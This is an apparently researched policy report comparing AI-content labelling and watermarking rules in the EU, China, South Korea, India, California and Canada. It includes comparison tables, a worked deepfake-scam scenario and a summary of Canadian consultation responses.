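From 2 December, the Omnibus also bans companies from offering AI systems in the EU that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, such as "nudify" apps. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Canada's new criminal offence applies to people who share the images, whereas the EU's ban also applies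 to the company that supplies the tool.

### How much editing counts?

Article 50(2) exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), published on 20 July, explain which tools it considers exempt. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts could read the Act differently.

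According to the law firm William Fry, correcting grammar, translating a text and technically enhancing a picture do not require marking. Marking is required for summaries and for paraphrasing that changes the meaning, style or structure. The requirement applies only to the final output, not to intermediate steps. The Commission also made narrow exceptions for technical material that stays within the businesses concerned, and for fleeting content in video games where marking isn't feasible and players know that AI is used.

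Some of the borderline cases in ISED's discussion paper are fairly clear under these rules. A phone that sharpens a photograph is probably doing technical enhancement, so the photograph needs no mark. A chatbot that writes a journalist's first draft has to mark the draft, but the newspaper doesn't have to label the finished article if an editor takes responsibility for it. A generator has to mark an instrumental backing track, but the musician who sings over it has to label the song only if it is a deepfake, for example because it imitates another singer's voice.

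The hardest case is a designer altering a real photograph with AI. Brightening the picture is standard editing, but removing a person could change what it seems to show. Providers have to decide in advance which software functions will add a mark, without knowing whether a user will remove a minor detail or something important.

### What counts as a deepfake?

Under the guidelines, content must meet four conditions to count as a deepfake. The first is an appreciable resemblance to the subject. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the final version is broader than the May draft, extending to subjects that could plausibly exist, and gives more weight to context when assessing whether people would take the content for real.

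The extension matters for disasters because an AI-made video of a fire in an invented but believable mountain village could frighten people. But the Act itself refers to "existing" places, so a company fined over such a video could reasonably argue in court that the Act doesn't cover it.

A deepfake needs a label even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone, as Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, explained when the Commission published the draft. This avoids a difficulty in Bill C-277, which might require a platform to work out what an anonymous uploader intended. It also means a company that uses an AI double of its chief executive has to tell staff that the double is AI-generated, although a notice in the training software or meeting room can be enough.

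### Satire and edited text

Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still have to disclose a deepfake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film could mention it in the opening credits, and a gallery could put a note in the exhibition leaflet. A comedian posting online could put the label beside the video instead of on it.

A parody in which Mark Carney rides a polar bear into the House of Commons probably needs no label, because nobody would take it for real. A deadpan clip in which he bans cars is harder to judge, because the word "evidently" leaves the same doubt about what counts as satire as "manifestly" does in Canada's election offence. A comedian who misjudges this in the EU may face an argument over where the label should go, while one in Canada could face a criminal charge.

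The exception for text is broader. AI-written articles on matters of public interest need no label if they have undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing them. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains that a superficial check doesn't count, and that readers should be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

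An AI-drafted wildfire evacuation notice would need a label if the system published it on its own, but not if a duty officer had properly checked it first. This seems sensible, because readers tend to distrust accurate text with an AI label, and the officer's review is more useful to them than knowing who wrote the draft. However, outsiders can't see how carefully anyone reviewed the text. Organisations that follow the EU's Code of Practice have to describe their review process but don't have to document each review.

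### What the Code of Practice asks of AI companies

Article 50 doesn't specify which technology to use. That detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which has one section for providers and another for deployers.

Providers that sign the Code agree to mark images, audio, video and text documents with both digitally signed metadata and, in case a platform strips the metadata, an invisible watermark. In future, a provider can use a single technique if it can prove that this works as well as using both. Fingerprinting and logs of past output are optional.

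Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Passages shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) need no mark. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, who are less likely to treat a doubtful result as proof.

For everything else that the public may see, providers must offer a free public detector. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but it may never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Providers must also delete the files people upload for checking. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found public detectors from only six of 13 large companies.

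People with a suspicious video still wouldn't know which company's detector to try. Signatories have to address this by 2 February 2027, for example by building a shared detector or giving the content a readable "signpost" to the right detector. Google may have a head start because it already works with OpenAI, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and others on SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

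The marks are supposed to withstand cropping, compression, screenshots and filming of the screen, as far as this is technically feasible. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Until the EU endorses common tests, providers can use their own, with or without outside experts. This is the Code's main technical weakness, because a provider could choose tests that its watermark is likely to pass.

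Bontcheva and colleagues' code also does little to control what happens after a file leaves the generator. Signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, and can't sell tools for stripping marks. Developers of open-source models only have to advise users against removal. Signatories that run platforms are merely "encouraged" to preserve metadata, although it often disappears there.

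### The EU's common icon

Deployers that sign the Code agree to mark deepfakes with an icon or label built around the letters "AI". The EU offers a free set of icons: one with the word "generated", one with "modified", and a plain one to which deployers can add their own text. Deployers can also design an equivalent label instead.

The icon must be noticeable without a click, so deployers cannot hide it in a description that viewers have to open. In a video, it must appear at the start, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake must begin with a spoken notice, or with a recognisable sound if the deployer explains that sound to the public.

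The EU tested icon designs in several member states. Icons that included a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand. The drafters planned to publish the study, but in their summary they report no test of whether the icon helped people judge a claim. They also don't claim that it does, and they describe the label as information about a picture's origin, not its trustworthiness. Experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that many viewers won't make that distinction.

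### What changed between the drafts

ISED presents the Code's history as evidence that the division of duties is still unsettled. It says the drafters removed or simplified requirements in an early draft after concerns about the burden of compliance. Six independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation. They published a first draft in December 2025, a second in March 2026 and the final Code on 10 June.

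An earlier draft of the Code, as described by the legal news site Mondaq, expected companies that build generative models to mark their models' output. The final Code only encourages them to. This is probably the most important change, because an app doesn't need its own marking system if the model it uses already marks its output. In early 2025, small apps built on other companies' models were the worst at marking. Their providers are still legally responsible, but they may now have to find a way to mark content themselves.

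The earlier draft also called for compatible marks on a video's picture, sound and text, so that its AI origin would remain detectable if somebody replaced the soundtrack. The final version has no such rule. Under the first draft, deployers were to distinguish fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. In the final Code, distinguishing "generated" from "modified" content is optional.

The Code became stricter about text, though other changes made it more lenient. The earlier draft allowed providers to rely on fingerprints or logs where marks were unreliable, as they are for text. The final version requires them to watermark all but very short text, and logs alone aren't enough.

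The drafters kept the central requirements, which were two layers of marking for most media and free detectors. They had no power to weaken Article 50 itself, and the only concession on marking there was a four-month delay for older systems. Complaints about burden can therefore shape the technical details, but this history is weak evidence that a marking law is unworkable.

### Who has signed?

By 18 November 2026, the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the providers' section. Midjourney, xAI, Amazon and Adobe were not on the list.

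The EU's Code is voluntary, like Canada's 2023 code, which Google, Meta and OpenAI never signed. But the duties in Article 50 that the EU's Code supports are mandatory. A company that signs can point to the Code's measures to show that it complies, though signing is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to convince regulators case by case that its own approach is adequate.

A company's absence from the list doesn't prove that it leaves its content unmarked. Midjourney has to mark the pictures it offers in the EU whether it signs or not, and Adobe helped to found C2PA. The deployers' list is long, but it includes many small consultancies and advertising agencies and few of the large news organisations whose content Europeans see every day.

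### Compliance and enforcement so far

There is little evidence yet on whether companies obey the rules. In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, all but two files had a machine-readable mark, which is encouraging. But the grace period was still running for older systems, so the test can't show how many companies were breaking the law. Luma, whose tool made the two unmarked files, is not on the list of signatories. A repeat of the test in early 2027 would be much more informative.

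The Commission mentions no investigation or fine in its updates on the Code up to 18 November, although it might announce those elsewhere. The marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December, so a decision against one of them by now would be surprising.

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities split enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or another company in the same group also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers, such as a Spanish agency that posts an unlabelled deepfake. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, the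 Office has four months to say whether it will.

### What Canada could copy

Global News' *Europe's new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026) raised a question that the consultation had left open. The technical requirements would be the easiest part to copy. Companies that serve Europe already have to mark their output and build detectors, so doing the same for Canadians should cost them little. But they don't have to, because the Code covers systems offered in the EU, and a provider may limit an online detector to users there. A Canadian rule could require equal access without requiring any new technology.

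Canada could also borrow the exceptions for standard editing and for text under editorial responsibility, along with the Commission's examples. The EU lets anyone use its icons, but a Canadian version would also need to work in French, where the abbreviation is "IA". The Code allows for national language laws, so a bilingual icon could follow the same design. Canadian researchers would still have to test it, because a label with four letters and two sets of words may be harder to read quickly.

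The EU's institutions are harder to replace. Canada has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office and no general AI law for a code of practice to support. The Digital Safety Commission proposed in Bill C-34 would have no power to make image generators mark their output. Parliament could extend the commission's mandate or give the job to another regulator.

Canada also has less bargaining power than the EU, which has about 450 million people, so few large AI companies would leave it rather than add a watermark. Some smaller companies might stay out of Canada if it set a separate standard, but would have little reason to if it accepted the EU's marks. Signatories already have to keep records of how they comply and test their marks, and a Canadian regulator could ask for the same records. The regulator would still need staff who can judge whether a company's tests are sound.

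## What do China, South Korea, India and California require, and how do the rules compare?

By December 2026, China, South Korea, India and California all had rules in force on marking or labelling AI-generated content. The EU's rules apply to companies that offer AI tools and to professional users. China and India also regulate the platforms where people see the content, as Bill C-34 would, and California will start in January 2027.

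### China: confirmed, possible and suspected

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025, longer than any of the others. They define AI-generated content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information made with AI, according to the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). The definition applies whether or not people could mistake the content for a real recording, so it covers the minister's CN Tower video as well as a fake wildfire.

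Every AI generation service must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Services that could easily mislead people, such as face swapping and voice imitation, must also add a label that people can see or hear. A video must show this label when it starts, and an audio clip needs a spoken notice or a recognisable pattern of sounds. If users can download the content, the downloaded file must include the visible or audible label too.

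The measures only encourage invisible watermarks, which is a weakness because metadata is the easiest mark to lose. But a mandatory national standard makes the marks uniform, so platforms in China should have less of the trouble that Pinterest had with Google's metadata. The standard specifies the placement, colour and clarity of visible labels and explains how to embed hidden ones, according to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European businesses. It also counts anyone who offers a generator to the public, even through a programming interface, as a provider, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

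Platforms have to check uploads for this metadata and put a notice next to AI content. The wording depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform states this as a fact.
- If the metadata shows nothing but the uploader declares that AI made it, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

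Using several labels is more honest than using one, because viewers can see how sure the platform is. It makes sense to label content only "possibly" AI-generated when the uploader declares it, since people can pass off real content as fake as well as fake content as real. For example, someone could repost genuine footage of police violence and declare it AI-generated.

The "suspected" notice is the riskiest. In the earlier wildfire example, more than two-thirds of the pictures the detector flagged were real. A platform in China that relied on this detector would label them all as suspected AI, and the measures include no procedure for the photographers to contest the label.

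Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or offer tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether a new app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. Neither Article 50 nor C-34 places a similar duty on app stores, although they are well placed to notice a small image app that doesn't mark its output.

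A user can ask a generator company for a copy without the visible label. The company may agree once it has explained the user's own duty to label, and it must keep logs for at least six months. This option is useful to an advertising agency that wants to place the notice itself, but also to a scammer. The hidden label stays in the file, though, and the logs could help police find whoever asked for the copy. The logs could also help officials find the maker of a satirical video, a danger to free expression that ISED raises in the discussion paper.

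The measures list no fines. Regulators punish violations under other laws, so the text alone doesn't show what a company risks.

### South Korea: duties now, fines later

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31 gives companies that offer AI products or services three duties. They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI or AI that the Act classes as high-impact, for example in the terms of use. They must label the output as AI-generated. If sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality, companies must also disclose that AI made them in a way that users can clearly recognise.

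The advance notice does little about deepfakes, because the person who reads an app's terms is usually the one making the video. The labels can help later viewers only if they stay with the file. The implementing decree allows more flexible labelling while content stays inside a service than once it leaves, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Article 31 puts no duty on the person who uses the tool or on a platform where the video ends up.

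TRT World puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is very little for a company the size of OpenAI or Google. Grounds for a fine include disobeying a corrective order and failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Large foreign companies must appoint one, which gives the government someone in the country to send orders to.

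The science ministry is generally deferring these fines, along with investigations, for a grace period of at least one year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. A sexual deepfake might qualify, but an unlabelled investment video probably wouldn't. As of December 2026, the labelling duties are law, but few companies risk a penalty for ignoring them.

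*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that the grace period would last several years. It quotes the ministry's stated aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism is fair about penalties, but companies that expect to stay in the country have some reason to prepare. Investigations are also on hold, so there is little enforcement to learn from. By contrast, election officials were already counting thousands of violations of the separate ban on campaign deepfakes in 2025.

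### India: labels and three-hour removal

India's government added its rules to existing regulations for online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. It published the final text on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect on 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Platforms had ten days to adapt to the final text, though a draft had been public since October 2025.

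According to a news report on LexisNexis, the rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning sound, images or video that appear real and were created or altered with AI. This is close to C-34's definition of synthetic content, which also leaves out text. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work don't count.

The exception for good-faith work depends on why someone made the content. A realistic video of a burning town, made to train firefighters, would be exempt. If someone posts a ten-second clip of it during a real fire, the platform has to judge from the clip alone why the video was made.

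Large social media platforms in India must ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check, and label synthetic content prominently, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment*. Nobody may remove the labels or metadata. Intermediaries that offer AI generators must also label the output, according to the industry body DSCI's *Analysis IT (Intermediary Liability and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*.

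The question will remind honest users to disclose, but checking the answers is much harder. If a scammer answers no and the file has no mark, the platform has to rely on detection software, which produces false alarms. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* also describes wider duties to detect content proactively. It is unclear whether C-34 would require platforms to scan uploads for synthetic content.

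The same amendments cut the deadline for obeying a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not only AI content. According to DW, authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order.

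A three-hour takedown deadline is short enough to stop a fraudulent investment advertisement before it reaches most of its potential victims, if an official has noticed it. It also leaves a platform almost no time to question an order against a satirical video of a minister. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours and covers only intimate images.

India relies on liability more than on fines. A platform is generally not liable for what its users post, but it could lose that protection if it neglects its duties. Companies can't easily calculate this risk, so cautious ones may label or remove too much.

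### California: hidden marks first

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's transparency rules. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the act, worked with EU lawmakers on the approach, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026).

The first version of California's AI Transparency Act was in force for less than two months. It applied only to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users, whose companies had to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one and provide a free detection tool. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the user threshold and the duty to offer a visible disclosure, so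 descriptions of the Act written before October are often wrong about whom it covers.

Under the law's current wording, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, anyone who makes a generator publicly accessible in California must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio it produces, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover text. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be compatible with widely recognised standards and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

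C2PA metadata follows a widely recognised standard but is easy to lose, so many companies will probably need a watermark as well, though skilled attackers can remove that too. California's lawmakers set no minimum detection rate that would settle whether these measures are enough. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gap in EU law, which requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable but doesn't define these terms operationally.

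California now calls the free tool a disclosure verification tool. People must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and the tool must show any provenance data it finds. It may reveal personal information only with the consent of the person concerned. A company can direct users to another organisation's tool instead of building its own, which could lead to shared detectors. These would help someone who has a suspicious video but doesn't know which company's generator may have made it. Free detectors are a legal duty in California but only a commitment in a voluntary code in the EU.

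California requires no mark for minor modifications, which its law lists as sharpening, resizing, cropping, converting the file, reducing noise, and changing brightness, contrast or colour. The list makes the exemption clear to designers, but cropping can change a picture's meaning more than a filter can, for example by removing the person a politician is shouting at.

The Act also exempts certain video games and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had argued that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices to speak, and that a label could misrepresent their speech as synthetic and reveal their disability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported this argument in its analysis for lawmakers, *SB 1000* (2026). C-34 has no similar exception. If a Canadian with ALS posted a video narrated by an AI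 copy of their old voice, a platform might have to label it as synthetic content, unless the Digital Safety Commission's criteria excluded it.

### Why California dropped the visible option

Becker objected that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and everything else is authentic. The German experiment gives this some support, because labels made the unlabelled posts slightly more credible. TechNet, an industry group, also called the visible labelling requirements "unfeasible".

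The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported much of the bill but objected to this change, arguing that a visible disclosure is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. The objection is especially strong for the last months of 2026, when companies have to embed hidden marks in their pictures but the Act doesn't yet require platforms to show viewers the information in those marks.

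The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes an easy way to forge a hidden mark. Someone gives a generator a real photograph, and the generator returns it unchanged except for an added AI watermark. The record of whether the system "created or altered" the content helps a little, because an accurate record would not present the photograph as created by AI. But if a platform showed only the label "AI", viewers would still doubt a genuine picture.

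### Platforms in 2027, cameras in 2028

An earlier amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), sets the next duties. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data that follows an established standard. They must tell users when the data reliably shows that an AI system or a camera made the content, and let users inspect the data. They must also avoid knowingly stripping the data, as far as technically feasible.

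This could change a lot, because all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credentials from a Sora video. But the Act will only require platforms in California to read marks, so if a scammer has removed them, a platform won't have to look for other signs of AI.

Phones, cameras and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 2028 must offer the option to embed a hidden disclosure of the device's name and the time of recording, and the option must be on by default. The committee describes the overall plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels online. None of the other regimes compared here puts a duty on camera makers.

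The penalty for breaking the Act is US$5,000 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year would cost about US$1.8 million. Only the state's attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue. SB 1000 ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that is now legal, such as failing to offer a visible label in August.

There is some indirect evidence of compliance. Nearly all the files in the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues had a machine-readable mark, but the California and EU rules had started at the same time, so the test can't show which of them, if either, led to the marking. The test also took place before SB 1000 extended the Act to small generators.

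### Can Washington override California?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, a state can also lose some federal broadband money if its AI laws are "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither measure is a statute. By 29 November neither the task force nor the Commission's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law, so California's Act remains in force.

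Congress could override California's rules, but the leading bill has become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Marking pictures doesn't obviously fall under any of these. In November Trahan, a Democrat, also called for letting stricter state laws stand, and her party will control the House from January.

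The federal threat to the Act therefore looks small for now. A court could still rule against it on other grounds, as one did with California's disclaimer requirement for election deepfakes. But hidden provenance data interferes much less with speech than a disclaimer that fills the screen.

### The rules side by side

| | Who is bound | Media | Visible or hidden | Main exceptions | Penalty | Start date |
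|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generator services, platforms, app stores and users | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Both | Users can request a copy without the visible label | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Companies that offer AI products or services | Generative AI output, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Notice or label; users must clearly recognise it on deepfakes | More flexible labelling inside a service | Up to 30 million won, generally deferred until at least January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
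| India | Platforms and other intermediaries, including those with AI generators; users of large platforms must declare | Realistic images, audio and video | Both | Routine editing, accessibility, good-faith educational or design work | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts | 20 February 2026 |
| California | Makers of public generators; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Images, audio and video | Hidden; platforms must show the information from 2027 | Minor edits, certain video games, assistive technology until 2029 | US$5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September |
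| EU | Providers and professional deployers | Text, images, audio and video for marks; deepfakes and some text for labels | Hidden marks from providers, visible labels from deployers | Standard editing; for labels, also personal use and text under editorial responsibility | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems |
| Canada (Bill C-34) | Operators of regulated social media services | Realistic sound and images | A label; regulations could set its form | Private messages; regulations could add others | Up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | Not in force |

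### One fake investment video

Suppose a scammer uses a popular app to make a video in which Mark Carney recommends an investment platform, then posts it as an advertisement on a large social media site. Assume that the app and the site operate in all six places, that C-34 is in force, and that its criteria cover the video.

The app's maker can act first. China, California and the EU require the maker to embed a hidden mark in the video, and China also requires a visible notice unless the scammer has asked for a copy without one. South Korea requires the maker to disclose clearly that AI made the video. India requires a label and provenance data if the maker counts as an intermediary. C-34 does not require the maker to mark the video.

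The scammer crops out any visible notice and uploads the file. In China and India, the site asks whether the video is AI-made, and the scammer lies. If the hidden mark has survived, the Chinese site finds it and tells viewers that AI made the video, and the Indian site's checks should also catch it. Starting in January, a site in California will have to show the information in the mark. Under C-34, a site would have to take adequate measures to label the video, and reading the mark would be an obvious one.

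Neither the EU's Article 50 nor South Korea's Article 31 gives the site such a duty. The EU rule requires the scammer, as a deployer, to add the visible label, and scammers will not comply.

A more careful scammer removes the hidden mark or uses a downloaded model that never adds one. The site in California then finds no mark and has no further duty under the Act. The sites in China, India and Canada can still use detection software. If the software flags the video, the site in China tells viewers that it suspects AI, while the sites in India and Canada show an ordinary label that doesn't indicate how uncertain the finding is.

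Only India's rules combine labelling with a duty to remove a video like this. The site must take it down within three hours of an order from a court or the government. In the other five places, the labelling rules would let the advertisement stay up with a notice, although other laws or the site's own policies might get it removed. Before it comes down, some viewers may have left their phone numbers, as Doug Lloyd did, and none of these rules covers the calls that follow.

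### What the comparison teaches

C-34 is the only one of the six that does not require companies that make AI generators to mark their output. Canadian platforms would still benefit if companies added marks in every country, not just where other governments require them, but Canadian regulators would have no control over how durable those marks are.

Marking AI content and reading the marks also work much better together. The EU requires generator companies to add marks but doesn't require platforms to look for them, and C-34 would regulate platforms without ensuring that they have marks to find. China already requires both, and California will from January. These rules wouldn't catch careful scammers, but they should reduce the number of labels lost because a platform ignored or deleted the metadata.

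What each set of rules covers depends on its purpose. The CN Tower video would need a hidden mark in China, California and the EU, but it falls outside the Indian and Canadian definitions because nobody would take it for real. California and the EU to some extent separate the question of whether content is AI-made from whether people would take it for real. Both require hidden marks on nearly all AI-made pictures, and the EU requires visible labels only on deepfakes and certain texts. This limits the number of notices people see, but it relies on someone to check the rest for hidden marks.

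None of this shows that the public has become better at recognising AI content. ISED writes in the discussion paper that evidence on this "remains limited", and four of the five regimes in force began only in 2026. Lawmakers chose their rules before much of the research was available. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) describes how researchers were still advising an EU working group in March 2026 on how to design labels that inform people without overwhelming them.

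The platform audits count how many files get a label. They don't test whether viewers notice the label or judge the next video better, so even perfect compliance wouldn't show whether labels help them.

California may provide a better test. If a large platform starts showing provenance information there in January 2027 but not in neighbouring states, researchers could give people in both places the same posts, before and after the change, and compare how many they identify correctly. If the platform introduces the feature everywhere at once, more people will benefit, but researchers will have no comparison group.

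## What should be marked, by whom, and what did respondents say?

The Canadian consultation leaves open which AI-generated content should be marked and who should mark it. The two questions are connected. A company that runs an image generator knows that AI made a picture, but it can't know whether the picture will deceive anyone, because that depends on the caption, the audience and current events. A rule that covers all AI-generated content can therefore apply to generator companies, but a rule that covers only deceptive content has to involve someone who sees how the content is used.

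### Four borderline cases

In April 2026, three months before the consultation opened, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage published *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*. The MPs recommended that the government require standardised, visible labels on "all fully synthetic or AI-generated content". They also wanted a labelling framework for AI-assisted content, to distinguish it from content made entirely by AI.

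The Canadian Bar Association (CBA), which represents lawyers, proposed a narrower rule in its response to the consultation. It would require disclosure only where people would reasonably believe AI-generated or AI-altered content is authentic, according to CBA National Magazine. Creators wouldn't have to disclose AI help that doesn't change what the content represents.

The two proposals would probably treat the borderline cases in ISED's discussion paper as follows:

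| Case | Heritage committee | Canadian Bar Association |
|---|---|---|
| A phone applies AI processing to a photograph before saving it | Perhaps a label for AI assistance | No label, unless the processing changes what the photograph shows |
| A journalist heavily rewrites an AI first draft | A label for AI assistance | Probably no label |
| A designer alters a real photograph with AI | A label for AI assistance | A label only if the edit changes what the picture represents and viewers would take it as authentic |
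| A musician sings over an AI backing track | A label for work shared by a person and AI | Unclear, because listeners may assume that musicians played it |

None of the four is fully synthetic, so the committee's framework for AI-assisted work would have to address them all. If the framework covered ordinary phone processing, nearly every new photograph would need a label, and viewers would learn almost nothing from it.

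The CBA's test is also hard to apply to some phone photographs. Some phones can combine several shots so that everyone in a group photograph is smiling. Everyone pictured was there, but the moment shown never happened. Viewers might disagree about whether the result is a better photograph or a false one.

Only the journalist knows how much of the draft remains in the article. Rewriting weakens a text watermark, so a regulator would have to rely mostly on the journalist's word.

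The committee faced a similar problem with copyright. It asked the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence to determine how much human involvement an AI-assisted work needs to qualify for copyright. The answer wouldn't settle the labelling question, because a song could contain enough human work for copyright and still need a label for its AI-generated backing track.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

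Meta tried a broad rule in 2024, when it began putting "Made with AI" on Facebook and Instagram posts if the uploader declared the use of AI or if Meta found signs of it in the file. Some photo-editing programs recorded the use of AI retouching tools in a picture's metadata, so the label appeared on real photographs with minor edits. ISED writes that critics found the label too broad to be meaningful.

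That July Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it on the post itself for content Meta identified as AI-generated.

Metadata can support this distinction. IPTC's photo standard has one code for a picture that AI generated and another for a picture with AI-made parts. But neither code distinguishes a patch of sky that replaced a power line from a crowd added to an empty campaign rally. Meta's revised rule would put the notices for both edits in the menu, where few viewers would look.

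The photographers' complaint was fair, and moving the notice resolved it. But the amount of AI in a picture doesn't reliably indicate how misleading it is. A fake crowd can mislead viewers even if it fills only a tenth of the frame, while a picture of a dragon made entirely with AI deceives nobody.

### Whose views are available?

ISED hadn't released the submissions by early December 2026, but three respondents had published their submission or a summary of it: the CBA, Michael Geist and the digital rights group OpenMedia. All three work on law or digital policy, and the residents who filled in the anonymous survey may have quite different views.

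We found no submissions to the consultation from creators' groups, news publishers, technology companies or small-business groups, though some may have responded without publishing anything. Creators and businesses set out their views in earlier inquiries, which give some idea of what they might have said. We found nothing similar on labelling from news publishers, although they have a lot at stake because they use AI in their own work and readers tend to distrust accurate stories with an AI label.

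Geist is more concerned with disclosure by AI companies than with labels. He proposes an AI Transparency Act that would make these companies publish their policies on safety and on escalating concerns, disclose which works are in their training data, and report each year on government and police demands for user data. Geist (2026) welcomed Bill C-34's labelling duty in June but wrote in September that it doesn't fully solve the problem of identifying synthetic content that can mislead.

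OpenMedia (2026) asks for more marking than the other two. It wants visible and invisible watermarks, provenance metadata, and standard icons and categories to reduce inaccurate labels. It considers labelling one of the most direct remedies for content of uncertain origin, but inadequate without other measures, including a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative uses of AI. It would limit chatbot notices to consequential moments to avoid "disclosure fatigue", but it proposes no such limit for content labels, which people could also tire of.

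The measures OpenMedia proposes have support elsewhere. According to openparliament.ca, an MP told a committee that a member of the government's AI task force had recommended visible labelling, source transparency requirements, metadata and digital watermarks.

### Why label everything AI makes?

Artists have reason to want broad labels even on content that deceives nobody about an event, because they compete with AI-made work and think audiences should know which work is AI-made. Warren Sonoda, president of the Directors Guild of Canada, told the Heritage committee that the guild's members were worried about the lack of guardrails around synthetic media, according to Playback's *Human authorship and copyright in the face of AI* (2025).

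Another witness, Dave Anctil, pointed to the Velvet Sundown, a fake band with millions of plays on Spotify. Véronique Guèvremont said that AI generated more than 10 percent of the tracks released each day on some music services. She also cited a forecast by an international federation of creators' rights societies that AI could cost creators 24 percent of their revenue by 2028. The federation has an interest in the result, but the competition it describes is real.

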